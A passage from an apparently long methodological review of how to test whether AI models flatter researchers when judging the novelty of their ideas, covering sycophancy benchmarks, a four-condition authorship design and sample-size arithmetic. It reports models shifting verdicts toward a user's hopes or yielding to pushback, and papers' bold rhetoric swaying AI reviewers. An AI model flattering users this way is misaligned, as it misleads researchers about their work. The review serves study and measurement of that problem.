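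Guo and colleagues also tested a version in which the user said "I believe" and one that credited the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more often as the authority increased. For GPT-5.4, authority changed how switching rose with uncertainty but not the switching rate at *H* = 0. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that a user's claimed expertise hardly matters. The general effect of authority does not necessarily conflict with that finding, because the physician and the economists are outside experts whose opinion is real evidence.

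### Why consistency does not show knowledge

MUSE works fairly well for multiple-choice questions because a model that lacks the answer often spreads its guesses over several options. But on a novelty question, a model that wasn't trained on the paper that answers the question may answer "new" all 50 times. Its entropy is then 0, the same as if its training had covered the literature and it had correctly found no match.

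MUSE could therefore mislabel a sensible correction. Suppose the model labels the resonance-graph idea "new" 50 times out of 50, and the user replies that Lin and colleagues published it in 2023. If the model then changes its verdict, MUSE would classify the change as pure sycophancy, even though the user had supplied a fact the model lacked.

A better measure for novelty would be the entropy of the papers the model names in repeated recall tests. A model that names a different paper each time is guessing. But a model that always answers "none", or always names the same wrong paper, also has an entropy of 0, so the tester also has to check the replies against the known paper.

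A model that gives the same answer every time in a test might still give a different one if asked again. Huang and Zhang calculate that after 21 identical answers, the chance of a different answer could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives about 6% after 50 answers and 3% after 100.

MUSE also applies pressure after the model has answered, while a researcher usually reveals their hopes for an idea when presenting it. Results for one kind of pressure may not predict results for another, so a model that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may still flatter an author. Huang and Zhang ranked models by how far a stated opinion moved them and again by how far a bare challenge did. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points under a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 under a mild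 challenge.

### BASIL: comparing the shift with a rational update

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to measure how much of a shift goes beyond a reasonable response to evidence. They ask a model for a probability under three conditions: no opinion in the prompt, a third party's opinion, and the same opinion from the user. The third party's opinion serves as a control for whatever information the opinion carries. The extra effect of hearing it from the user is a change in log-odds:

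shift = ln[*p*(user) ÷ (1 − *p*(user))] − ln[*p*(third party) ÷ (1 − *p*(third party))]

BASIL also compares the model's stated probability with the one that its other estimates imply under Bayes' rule. For an outcome *X* and evidence *E*, the consistent answer is:

*P*\*(*X* given *E*) = *P*(*E* given *X*) × *P*(*X*) ÷ [*P*(*E* given *X*) × *P*(*X*) + *P*(*E* given not *X*) × (1 − *P*(*X*))]

The model supplies every number on the right, so nobody needs to know the true answer.

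To apply this to novelty, let *X* mean that the question is open and *E* that a search found no match. Suppose the model gives *X* a 50% probability before the search and estimates that a search would find no match for 95% of open questions and 40% of studied ones. The consistent answer after the search is then 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.20), or about 70%. If the model gives 70% when a colleague believes the idea is new and 85% when the user does, the shift in log-odds is about 0.89, so the odds are about 2.4 times higher. The error relative to the consistent answer grows from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points.

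A correct verdict does not rule out flattery, because flattery can also bring a model closer to the right answer. If the model had been too cautious and said 55% in the colleague's case, a flattering rise to 70% in the user's case would remove the error. Atwell and colleagues found that when models had reacted too weakly to the evidence, a user's opinion usually reduced their error.

Atwell and colleagues tested small and older models on predicting how conversations would end and on judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. When they asked the models directly for a probability, the user's opinion raised the odds by about 7% more than a third party's for Claude Haiku 4.5, and more than tripled them for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion produced about four-fifths of the total shift, so without that control the researchers would have wrongly attributed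 the whole shift to the opinion being the user's.

The method has several weaknesses, one of which is that its error depends on how the model is asked for a probability. In the no-opinion condition, Atwell and colleagues found an average error of 0.430 when they asked models how many times out of ten they would give an answer, and 0.306 when they asked for a probability directly. BASIL also checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still pass. Finally, the method relies on probabilities, but most researchers receive a written opinion. *Pander Score* (2026) addresses this last problem by measuring how strongly a model's ordinary prose supports a claim. It counts support as sycophancy when that support follows the user's apparent stance further than the supplied evidence justifies.

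A small shift is a good sign only if the model still responds to real evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer, which was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it 78% of the time. These rates make Opus look far less sycophantic, but it also followed suggestions from a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Instructions intended to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to good sources. A tester should therefore confirm that a model which ignores the user's hopes still changes its verdict when shown the paper that already answers the question.

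### Disagreement over what counts as sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers use "sycophancy" for several measurements. They describe five approaches: giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing images with misleading text, and having a second model label the answers. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Where that evidence is missing, they recommend narrower terms such as "agreeableness bias".

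Because of the inconsistency, tests can classify the same novelty verdict differently. Suppose an idea is new, and a model says so to its hopeful author but tells a stranger it is unsure. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false, so the model's answer to the author would not qualify. The authorship test would record a shift. MUSE would record nothing, because the model never abandoned an earlier answer. Readers can therefore learn little about novelty verdicts from a published "sycophancy rate" unless they know how the researchers measured it.

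The lack of human judgment is a smaller problem for the authorship test, which measures whether the verdict changes, not how the answer feels to the reader. The ownership variant assumes that authors want to hear "new", but a researcher about to spend a year on a project might prefer an early warning. Stating in the prompt which verdict the user hopes for removes that assumption. People still need to check how readers understand the answers, especially vague ones. Li and colleagues had three people label 140 responses and found substantial agreement with their automated judge, but the labels covered what the responses said about the user's conduct or opinions, not whether they came across as flattery.

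Newer work has started to involve users directly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) studies how people rate sycophantic assistants, including assistants that comment on participants' own email drafts. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) repeats the criticism that studies typically rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perception.

### Does preference training cause flattery?

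The usual explanation for flattery is training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows mathematically how such training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree, but it doesn't show how much of that tendency the model already had.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured that directly in three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually teach a model to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the models' scores after this stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training and at least 85% of the finished models' scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

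These results weaken the usual explanation but do not rule out human preferences as a cause. Developers often use existing chatbots to write the example answers, and Blank and colleagues showed that a model can inherit the habit of agreeing from the model that generated its training data. Preferences that shaped one chatbot could therefore influence the next. Later training also had a sizeable effect in some cases. The share of answers in which OLMo 3 7B agreed with a user's opinions rose from 79.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 93.5% in the final model. Most of that rise came after preference training, in a further stage that rewards checkable answers.

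Studies of other open models also find that yielding begins early in training, but their results differ on whether this includes yielding to pushback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds that models learn to follow a claim in the prompt during their initial training on text, and learn to yield to pushback later. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 29 model families and finds that both habits usually exist before the later stages of training, which can strengthen or weaken them.

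This evidence also undermines Guo and colleagues' claim that switching at *H* = 0 comes from preference training. They tested only finished models, and they acknowledge that they have not yet compared these with versions from before instruction training. None of these studies traced flattery about research ideas through training. If this flattery develops in the same way, changing preference training alone would leave much of it in place.

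## Running both tests together

An authorship test run without the answering paper can miss even heavy flattery, because a model that does not know the paper already calls nearly every idea new.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured a ceiling of this kind. It tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from cat names to job offers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, said yes to 91% of neutral questions ("Is Luna the better choice?") and 95% of leading ones ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). When the question also named the alternative, the figures were 56% and 85%. The effect of leading phrasing grew from 4 points to 29 because the lower starting rate left more room for an increase.

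One way to keep ignorance from being mistaken for sycophancy is to test only what the model knows. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* did this by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. This works for arithmetic and simple facts, but for novelty verdicts it would exclude ideas whose earlier versions are in obscure or recent papers, which are the papers researchers most need help with. Giving the model the earlier paper keeps those ideas in the test, and running the same ideas without the paper shows how much missing knowledge alone harms its verdicts.

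### The four conditions

The tester takes an idea that a published paper already answers and writes four versions of the request, presenting the idea as the user's or a stranger's and supplying or withholding the paper. When the paper is withheld, another on the same topic takes its place so that the list of papers stays the same length. Each version asks whether the idea has been studied and requires a YES or NO answer, with NO counted as "new".

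Three differences in the share of "new" verdicts summarise the results:

knowledge effect = share without the paper − share with it, for the same author

authorship effect = share for the user's idea − share for the stranger's, with the same papers

interaction = authorship effect with the paper − authorship effect without it

In this invented example, a tester runs one idea 20 times in each condition.

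| "New" verdicts out of 20 (invented numbers) | Stranger's idea | User's idea | Authorship effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper withheld | 17 (85%) | 18 (90%) | 5 points |
| Paper supplied | 2 (10%) | 11 (55%) | 45 points |
| Knowledge effect | 75 points | 35 points | Interaction: 40 points |

Supplying the paper corrects most of the wrong verdicts on the stranger's idea, but more than half of the verdicts on the user's idea are still wrong. A tester who had run only the tests in the top row would have seen a 5-point difference and concluded that the model does not flatter.

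Without the paper, the stranger's idea already scored 85%, so authorship could add at most 15 points. The interaction therefore does not mean that reading the paper made the model more flattering. The starting rate can matter even when it is not near 100%. Parikh found that when a change of wording raised a model's agreement with the neutral question by 10 points, its agreement with the leading question rose by only about 6.

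The tester also has to test the interaction itself, because the 45-point effect being statistically significant and the 5-point effect not being significant doesn't show that the two differ. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the bad inferences that make interaction studies appear to work. In the example, the interaction has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 73 points, so it is probably real for this idea, but its size is very uncertain.

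Existing data fill only part of the table. Zyskind varied whether the models received the paper that answered the question, but not whose question it was. His ordinary request began with the user saying they were about to start a research project, which implies that the question was theirs. Without the paper, GPT-6 Astra plainly called 42% of the 40 studied questions open, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 15%. With the paper, neither model plainly called any of them open. The invented 55% is far from anything he observed. But his users expressed no hope, and the match between question and paper may have been easy to see. An authorship test on these models probably needs a stronger cue or less obvious matches to detect an effect.

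### Diagnosing the pattern

| Withheld, stranger | Withheld, user | Supplied, stranger | Supplied, user | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Low | Missing knowledge, with no sign of flattery |
| High | High | Low | High | Missing knowledge, which hides flattery until the paper is supplied |
| Low | High | Low | High | Flattery, in a model that already knows the work |
| Low | High | Low | Low | Flattery that the paper overcomes |
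| High | Low | Low | Low | Missing knowledge, and harsher treatment of the user's idea |
| High | High | High | High | A model that always says "new", or one that misses the match |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | A model that knows the work and says so, or one that never says "new" |

*"High" and "low" refer to the share of "new" verdicts on ideas that earlier work answers.*

The fourth pattern is plausible for a model that half-remembers the paper, since MUSE found that models usually yield more when they are uncertain.

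A model that always says "new" shows no shift, so the design cannot detect flattery in it. To find out whether such a model misses the match, the tester can ask it directly whether the supplied paper answers the question. To detect a model that never says "new", the tester needs to include ideas known to be open.

Current models could treat users more harshly. With Parikh's main wording, 35 of the 106 models agreed significantly less with the leading question than with the neutral one, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less. Yet 105 of the 106 agreed more when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question. A model's agreement can thus fall with one way of expressing a preference and rise with another, so a tester should try at least two before concluding that the model doesn't flatter users.

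Averages over many ideas can also mislead, because verdicts without the paper depend heavily on whether the model can recall it. The tester can run the recall test on every idea first, then report results for recalled and unrecalled papers separately. For papers the model recalls, flattery can show up even when the paper is withheld, because the model calls few of the ideas novel when they are presented as a stranger's, which leaves room for that share to rise.

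An authorship effect of zero does not rule out influence from the user's hopes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates how far a suggestion pushes a model from how strongly the model favored its original answer, measuring both in log-odds. The answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. When an earlier paper plainly matches the idea, "studied" has a large lead, so a moderate push would leave every verdict unchanged. Asking for a probability as well as a verdict can reveal such a push. If the model gives a 3% chance that the stranger's idea is new and 12% for the user's, both verdicts are "studied", but the odds of being new are more than four times as high for the user's idea.

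### Controls

**Ideas known to be open** should also go through all four conditions, with the answering paper replaced by a closely related one that does not answer the question. Otherwise, a model that labels an idea "studied" whenever it is given a similar paper would appear to have a large knowledge effect. Zyskind's altered versions of studied questions serve this purpose. When he supplied the paper behind the original question, Astra wrongly labeled 5% of the altered questions as studied, and Sonnet mislabeled none.

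Models can favour an item because of where it appears. To guard against this, Sternlicht and colleagues ran each pair of ideas they compared three times in each order. The tester should randomise the position of the answering paper from idea to idea, but keep the papers in the same order for the user's and the stranger's copies of each idea.

**Fresh sessions.** As in any authorship test, every request needs a new session with memory switched off. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a remembered detail about the user that pointed to a wrong answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate from 24.3% to 52.3%. Memory could also hide flattery in this design, because a chatbot that has stored the fact that the user is developing the idea could treat the copy attributed to a stranger as the user's own.

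**Order of requests.** The tester should send the requests for all four conditions in one random order instead of finishing one condition before starting the next. When Zyskind ran one of his prompts a second time with the same papers, the share of hedged answers was 6.7 percentage points higher. If all the stranger's copies had gone out in one batch and all the user's in another, a difference like that would have looked like an authorship effect.

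### Why 20 runs on one idea are not 20 ideas

Repeated runs on one idea measure precisely how a model treats that idea, but the idea may be unusual. For example, the earlier paper that answers it might be famous, or the match between the two might be unusually hard to see.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repetition helps by giving 16 models 99 coding problems five times each. On average, a model either passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Counting every run as a separate observation made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

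The correlation between runs on the same problem, ρ, gives a rough exchange rate:

equivalent number of separate ideas = runs ÷ [1 + (runs − 1) × ρ]

The median ρ in the coding data was 0.74. At that value, 20 runs on one idea give about as much information as 1.3 ideas run once each. ρ may be different for novelty verdicts, and the coding experiment used a fairly low sampling temperature, which makes runs more alike. Some evidence suggests that repetition adds little here too. When Sternlicht and colleagues cut their judges of single ideas from three calls per verdict to one, no judge's score changed by more than 4.7 points.

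The ideas also need to come from different papers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants from each template. The standard deviation of scores across draws of 100 problems was 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 when they came from ten. Ten rewrites of the resonance-graph idea would similarly be much less informative than ten different ideas.

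If the tester runs out of ideas to test, rewording the prompt is probably more useful than repeating it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Its planning method added questions until none were left, then varied the prompt.

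### How many ideas are needed

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing two copies of the same request:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (ω² + σ²ᴀ/*K* + σ²ʙ/*K*) ÷ δ²

Here *n* is the number of ideas and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. The term ω² measures how much the true authorship effect varies between ideas, the two σ² terms measure how much each copy's verdicts vary between runs, and *K* is the number of runs per copy.

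With one run per copy, everything in the brackets reduces to *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of ideas whose verdict differs between the two copies. For a 20-point effect:

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − 0.04) ÷ 0.04

| Ideas whose verdict differs between copies | Ideas needed to detect a 20-point effect |
|---|---|
| 25% | 42 |
| 35% | 61 |
| 45% | 81 |

In the first row, the copies might differ because the model calls 22.5% of ideas "new" only when they are presented as the user's, and 2.5% change the other way. In the last row, the figures are 32.5% and 12.5%, so more of the changes cancel out and the effect is harder to detect.

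Whether repeats reduce these numbers depends on where the variation comes from. In one of Miller's illustrations, the chance of each answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sides. Each σ² is then 1/6 and ω² is 1/12 (Miller prints 1/9, which does not match the stated correlation). The tester would need 82 ideas with one run per copy, 30 with five runs and 20 with twenty, and more runs could never bring the number below 17. If the model instead gives nearly the same verdict on an idea every time, repeats barely reduce the number of ideas needed. A pilot with two or three runs per idea would show which case applies.

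The formula relies on a normal approximation that becomes unreliable with only a few dozen ideas, so 60 to 80 ideas is a sensible target. Testing 80 ideas in four conditions takes only 320 requests, but finding 80 ideas that each have a confirmed answering paper takes much more work.

Detecting an interaction takes more ideas than detecting the authorship effect alone. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, which here would be the authorship effect averaged over both paper conditions. The interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of the authorship effect with the paper supplied, if the two conditions vary equally and independently. A 20-point interaction would then need twice as many ideas as a 20-point authorship effect in that condition, or 120 to 160. If withholding the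 paper removes only 70% of a 20-point effect, the interaction is 14 points and the number of ideas doubles again. A tester who only wants to know whether the model flatters can skip the interaction, because measuring the authorship effect with the paper supplied is enough.

### What the design cannot show

The four conditions can show that authorship changes the verdict, but not why the model defers to the author. The deference may be flattery, or the model may be inferring that someone who presents an idea as their own has already checked the literature.

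Shapira and colleagues found that models also defer to sources other than the user. They added a false claim to factual questions and varied its stated source. Models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. This looks more like giving the user's word too much weight as evidence than like trying to please the user.

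The stranger's copy can also bias the model's judgment. Atwell and colleagues expected some flattery even when a third party held the opinion, because mentioning support for only one side hints at what the user thinks. A model might likewise guess that someone asking about a stranger's idea admires it, which would shrink the authorship effect, or hopes to find that a rival was not first, which would inflate it.

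Why a model defers matters for fixing the problem. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell significantly and the models' other abilities stayed largely intact, but the models became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A similar fix for novelty verdicts could make a model less willing to change its mind when someone shows it the answering paper.

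## Wrong novelty verdicts with other causes

A model can also call an old or ordinary idea new when nobody is hoping for that answer and the model has the earlier papers. In the four-condition design, the share of "new" verdicts would then be high in all four conditions. Experiments without a hopeful user suggest that the style of the idea, the wording of the request, and the way models use grading scales can cause these verdicts.

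### Questions that sound like research

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tests novelty judgments without a user hoping for a favorable verdict and without requiring the judges to remember the literature. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers published between January 2025 and April 2026. For each question, six language models read the earlier papers that the research had drawn on and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored the original question and the models' questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and whether they addressed a gap in the earlier papers. The judges could read those papers and were instructed to ignore anything else they knew about the field.

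Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred each of the "human authors' questions" from the finished paper and worded it, so only the substance of the questions is human. Human checkers looked at 50 of them and agreed every time that the paper addressed the question.

Two experts compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best question in 50 cases from language processing and machine learning. They chose the less obvious question without knowing where each had come from.

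| Which question is less obvious? | Human authors' | GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

One pair of questions started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under one particular rule. The human authors' question was how to build tree search into the training of language models. Both experts chose the human authors' question, but both judges chose GPT-5.5's.

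The judges' figures exaggerate their preference, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat a single question. A judge with no preference and no ties would put one of the five on top five times out of six, or 83% of the time. If it tied in 10% of cases, as Gemini did, it could still favour GPT-5.5 in up to 78%, or 39 of the 50, and Gemini favoured it in 41. DeepSeek put the authors' question alone at the top nine times, and a judge with no preference would do that about eight times at most. Neither result is good evidence that the judge favours model-written questions.

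The same arithmetic also affects the paper's finding that judges favour the models more strongly when they see all the questions together. When Gemini scored questions one at a time for non-obviousness, GPT-5.5's best question won 44.5% of the comparisons and tied 48.4%. With all six questions side by side, it won 79.3% and tied 12.4%. Even if Gemini had broken the ties at random, most would have gone to GPT-5.5, which had five of the six questions.

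The experts' preference holds despite this objection. They saw one GPT-5.5 question per pair, the best of its five, and still preferred the authors' question. The judges therefore seem to miss something that experts notice, although the experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs. A fairer test of the judges would compare the authors' question with one generated question picked at random.

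Sinhahajari and colleagues suggest that judges reward the language of research gaps. The experts remarked that many generated questions were framed as gaps in the literature but were narrow and closely tied to the papers supplied. GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap, a full point more than the authors' questions. But the models were told to list the gaps in the papers and ask about those, and the judges were told to give marks for doing so. The high scores may only show that the models followed their instructions. The study did not rescore the questions with the gap language removed, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

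Narrowness is a weaker explanation than the paper suggests. When asked directly, the two judges rated the authors' question as less tied to the source paper in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs. These ratings matched the first expert's choices 72% and 76% of the time, which the paper describes as strong agreement. However, the expert and the judges each chose the authors' question in most pairs, so chance alone would produce about 65% and 71% agreement. Agreement with the second expert was 46% and 50%, slightly below chance. New instructions led Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader questions, but the experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of cases.

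To check whether a model is responding to how an idea sounds, a tester can rewrite the idea in plain words, removing phrases such as "remains unexplored" but keeping the proposal the same. The tester presents both versions as a stranger's idea and supplies the relevant earlier paper each time. If the plain version gets a less favourable verdict, the writing style is responsible. Flattery would not explain the change because the idea is not the user's, and missing knowledge would affect both versions equally.

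### Ideas that claim to be new

Some texts state outright that the work is new. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) looked for such claims in the abstracts of 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the 2021 national research assessment. They compiled 282 three-word phrases, such as "a novel approach" and "the first evidence", and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts.

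ChatGPT models, which saw only titles and abstracts, gave articles with these phrases higher average quality scores in all four broad subject groups. The differences were small, 0.08 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and mostly concerned originality. In health and life sciences, articles with the phrases scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour.

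Those scores may be correct, since articles that claim to be the first of their kind often are. Checking this would require expert scores for each article. The national assessment deleted those, so Kousha and Thelwall had to use the average score of each article's department. Compared with that average, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases more favourably in 33 of 34 fields. But a department's average cannot show whether the article that claims to be new is more original than the others from that department. The models also had no earlier papers to check the claims against, so missing knowledge could explain part of the pattern.

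Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, avoided the first problem by comparing differently worded versions of the same papers. Two models rewrote 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, once with bolder claims of novelty and once with more cautious ones, with instructions to preserve the methods, results and meaning. Five models then reviewed every version. On average, bolder claims raised the overall score by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Versions with simpler or more sophisticated vocabulary changed the average score by less than 0.02 points, so rewriting alone does not explain the effect.

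The experiment measured scores for whole papers, not novelty verdicts. Its automatic checks covered items such as citations, equations and code, so some rewrites may have changed a paper's claims as well as how boldly they were stated. With those reservations, the experiment provides causal evidence for the pattern in the British data. It also suggests that modest wording lowers scores more than boastful wording raises them. A researcher who describes an idea cautiously could therefore get a less favourable novelty verdict than the idea deserves.

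Novelty claims can easily confound an authorship test. If one copy contains "I came up with this novel method" and the other contains "A stranger came up with this method", a difference between the verdicts could come from the author or from the word "novel". The tester should delete such claims from both copies. To measure the effect of a claim separately, the tester can keep the author the same and add a sentence such as "This is the first method of its kind" to one copy. Both prompts should include the answering paper, because a model that has no information about the earlier work might reasonably give the claim some weight. When the paper is there and contradicts the claim, the claim should make no difference.

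### The wording of the request

The request can affect a novelty verdict even more than the text of the idea does. In an early example from *GraphEval* (Feng, Sun and You, 2025), a model's verdict on one idea changed depending on whether the prompt was positive or negative. Sternlicht and colleagues have since studied the problem systematically with six models as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4.

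The labels came from reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages that praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with 47 of 50 of its readings. A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and it was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. The lower-novelty submissions met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones.

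A second set paired each of the 154 novel ideas with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from only the name of the research area. The researchers assumed that the human idea in each pair was more novel. They tested this assumption on 30 pairs, 25 of which a strong judge had got wrong. A computer science professor who did not know where the ideas came from chose the human one in all 30.

A judge's verdict on each pair was the idea it chose more often over six runs. One prompt told the judges that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another asked only which idea was novel. When the prompt didn't mention reviewers, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included a generated idea.

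| Accuracy, with ties counted as half | GPT-5.4, two human ideas | GPT-5.4, human and generated | Opus 4.6, two human ideas | Opus 4.6, human and generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed definition of novelty | 85.4% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| "Which did reviewers judge novel?" | 85.4% | 94.8% | 84.1% | 100% |
| "Which is novel?" | 78.2% | 45.8% | 75.6% | 86.0% |
| "Which did reviewers judge more novel?" | 81.2% | 62.7% | 81.5% | 86.7% |

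*The questions in the first column are shortened versions of the prompts.*

Flattery cannot explain these changes because no user had a stake in the answer, nor can missing knowledge, because the judge had the same knowledge of the literature under every prompt. Missing knowledge may still explain some of the mistakes within each row, since the judges received no papers in these runs. Supplying related papers helped only some judges.

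Sternlicht and colleagues are a little too strict in arguing that when two prompts produce different verdicts on the same pair, at most one can be right. One prompt asks the judge to predict what reviewers thought, and the other asks for its own opinion. The reviewer prompt may also help the judge pick out the idea that looks like a real conference paper, since no reviewer had seen the generated ones. To test whether writing style revealed which ideas were human, the researchers rewrote every idea in the same two-part format. The shifts kept their direction, and GPT-5.4 became more sensitive to the wording on human pairs too. The common format removes differences in style but not in subject matter, so the judge could still have used other clues.

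The distinction is of little help to someone asking whether an idea is new. Both questions are natural ways to ask, and the person could not tell from GPT-5.4's answer to the shorter one that its accuracy on that question was close to chance.

No prompt wording was best for every judge. The detailed prompt included three paragraphs of warnings, for example against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. When the judges assessed human ideas one at a time, deleting those paragraphs raised GPT-5.4's score by 10.0 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Wording can also determine which of two idea-generating systems looks more original. When judges compared the output of a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. In one case it moved the stronger model's share of wins by 29 points.

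Before an authorship test, the tester should ask the model about the same idea, with the same author and papers, in three or four neutral wordings. If the verdicts differ, the wording is affecting them. The authorship test can then use all of those wordings. Flattery should shift the verdict in the user's favour under most of them, while an effect that appears under only one may be caused by that prompt's wording.

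### Middling grades

Models asked to grade an idea's novelty tend to choose a grade near the middle of the scale. The clearest evidence comes from the RINoBench benchmark, which supplies an average of about 25 related papers for each of its 1,381 ideas. Its scale runs from 1, for an idea whose every aspect exists in earlier work, to 5, for a highly innovative one. The reference grades combine scores from reviewers who largely agreed. The benchmark also keeps only ideas for which an automated check could trace the reviewers' arguments to the idea itself or the supplied papers, so a missing paper should seldom explain a model's wrong grade.

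*Is this Idea Novel?* reports results for seven models on 277 of these ideas. The models mostly gave 3s and 4s, and none gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that deserved it. The main measure was macro-F1. For each grade, it combines how many of the ideas with that grade a model finds and how often the model is right when it gives that grade. It then averages the results over the five grades. GPT-5 scored highest, at 17.2 out of 100. Guessing at random, in proportion to how often each grade occurs, would score about 20.

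The models' grades differed from the correct grade by an average of 0.93 to 1.04 points on a five-point scale. A judge that ignored the ideas and always answered 3 would have done better, with an average error of 0.86 points.

*Think-Probe-Respond* found the same tendency in six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, whose macro-F1 ranged from 15.1 to 17.1. Only Gemini 3 Pro ever gave a correct 1 or 5. The paper argues that the models' grades understate their knowledge, because their written reasons resemble the reviewers'. In the earlier study, GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Very few of its arguments lacked support in the idea or the related papers.

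A model can cover the reviewers' points well and still give the wrong grade. GPT-5 wrote longer justifications than the reviewers did. A long list of similarities and differences will include most of what any reviewer might say, and the same list could accompany a grade of 2 or 4.

*Think-Probe-Respond* bases its second argument on the internal activity of nine open models. Each model reasoned about an idea using verbal descriptions of the five grades, without the numbers. A simple classifier trained on 1,104 other ideas with known grades then predicted the grade from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. The model received the description of that grade and wrote its justification. This procedure beat the best alternative method by an average of 22.3%, and most of the models could now identify some ideas at both ends of the scale.

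These results show that developers can reduce the pull towards the middle. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning had reached a better grade than the one the model would have given. The classifier learned from the reviewers' grades, so it may have learned only how often reviewers use each one. Macro-F1 with the new method was between 20.0 and 25.2, not far above random guessing. For three of the nine models, a classifier that read the internal state at the first word of the reasoning did about as well as one that read it at the end, or better, so whatever the classifier used in those models was largely present before they had reasoned about the idea.

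The pull is not universal in late 2026. When Zyskind gave GPT-6 Astra the paper that had already answered a question, the model graded the question's novelty near the bottom of the scale.

A middling grade for an old idea can look like politeness towards its author when the cause is a tendency to grade towards the middle of the scale. To tell the two causes apart, a tester can copy an idea from one of the supplied papers, present it as a stranger's, and ask the model whether it has been studied and what grade it deserves. If the model says that the question has been studied, names the right paper and still gives a 3, the fault lies in how it uses the scale, because it knows the earlier work and has nobody to flatter. Ideas that experts consider highly original provide a second check, because flattery would raise their grades while a pull towards the middle lowers them. These lower grades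 can make new work look less new, but this problem is separate from the reporting gap, which concerns what a model writes in an ordinary answer.

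## Searching for the earlier work and what searches miss

The tests described so far start with a published idea and the paper that contains it. A researcher with their own idea does not know whether such a paper exists. If the model cannot recall one, the only way to find out is to search.

### How a literature check works

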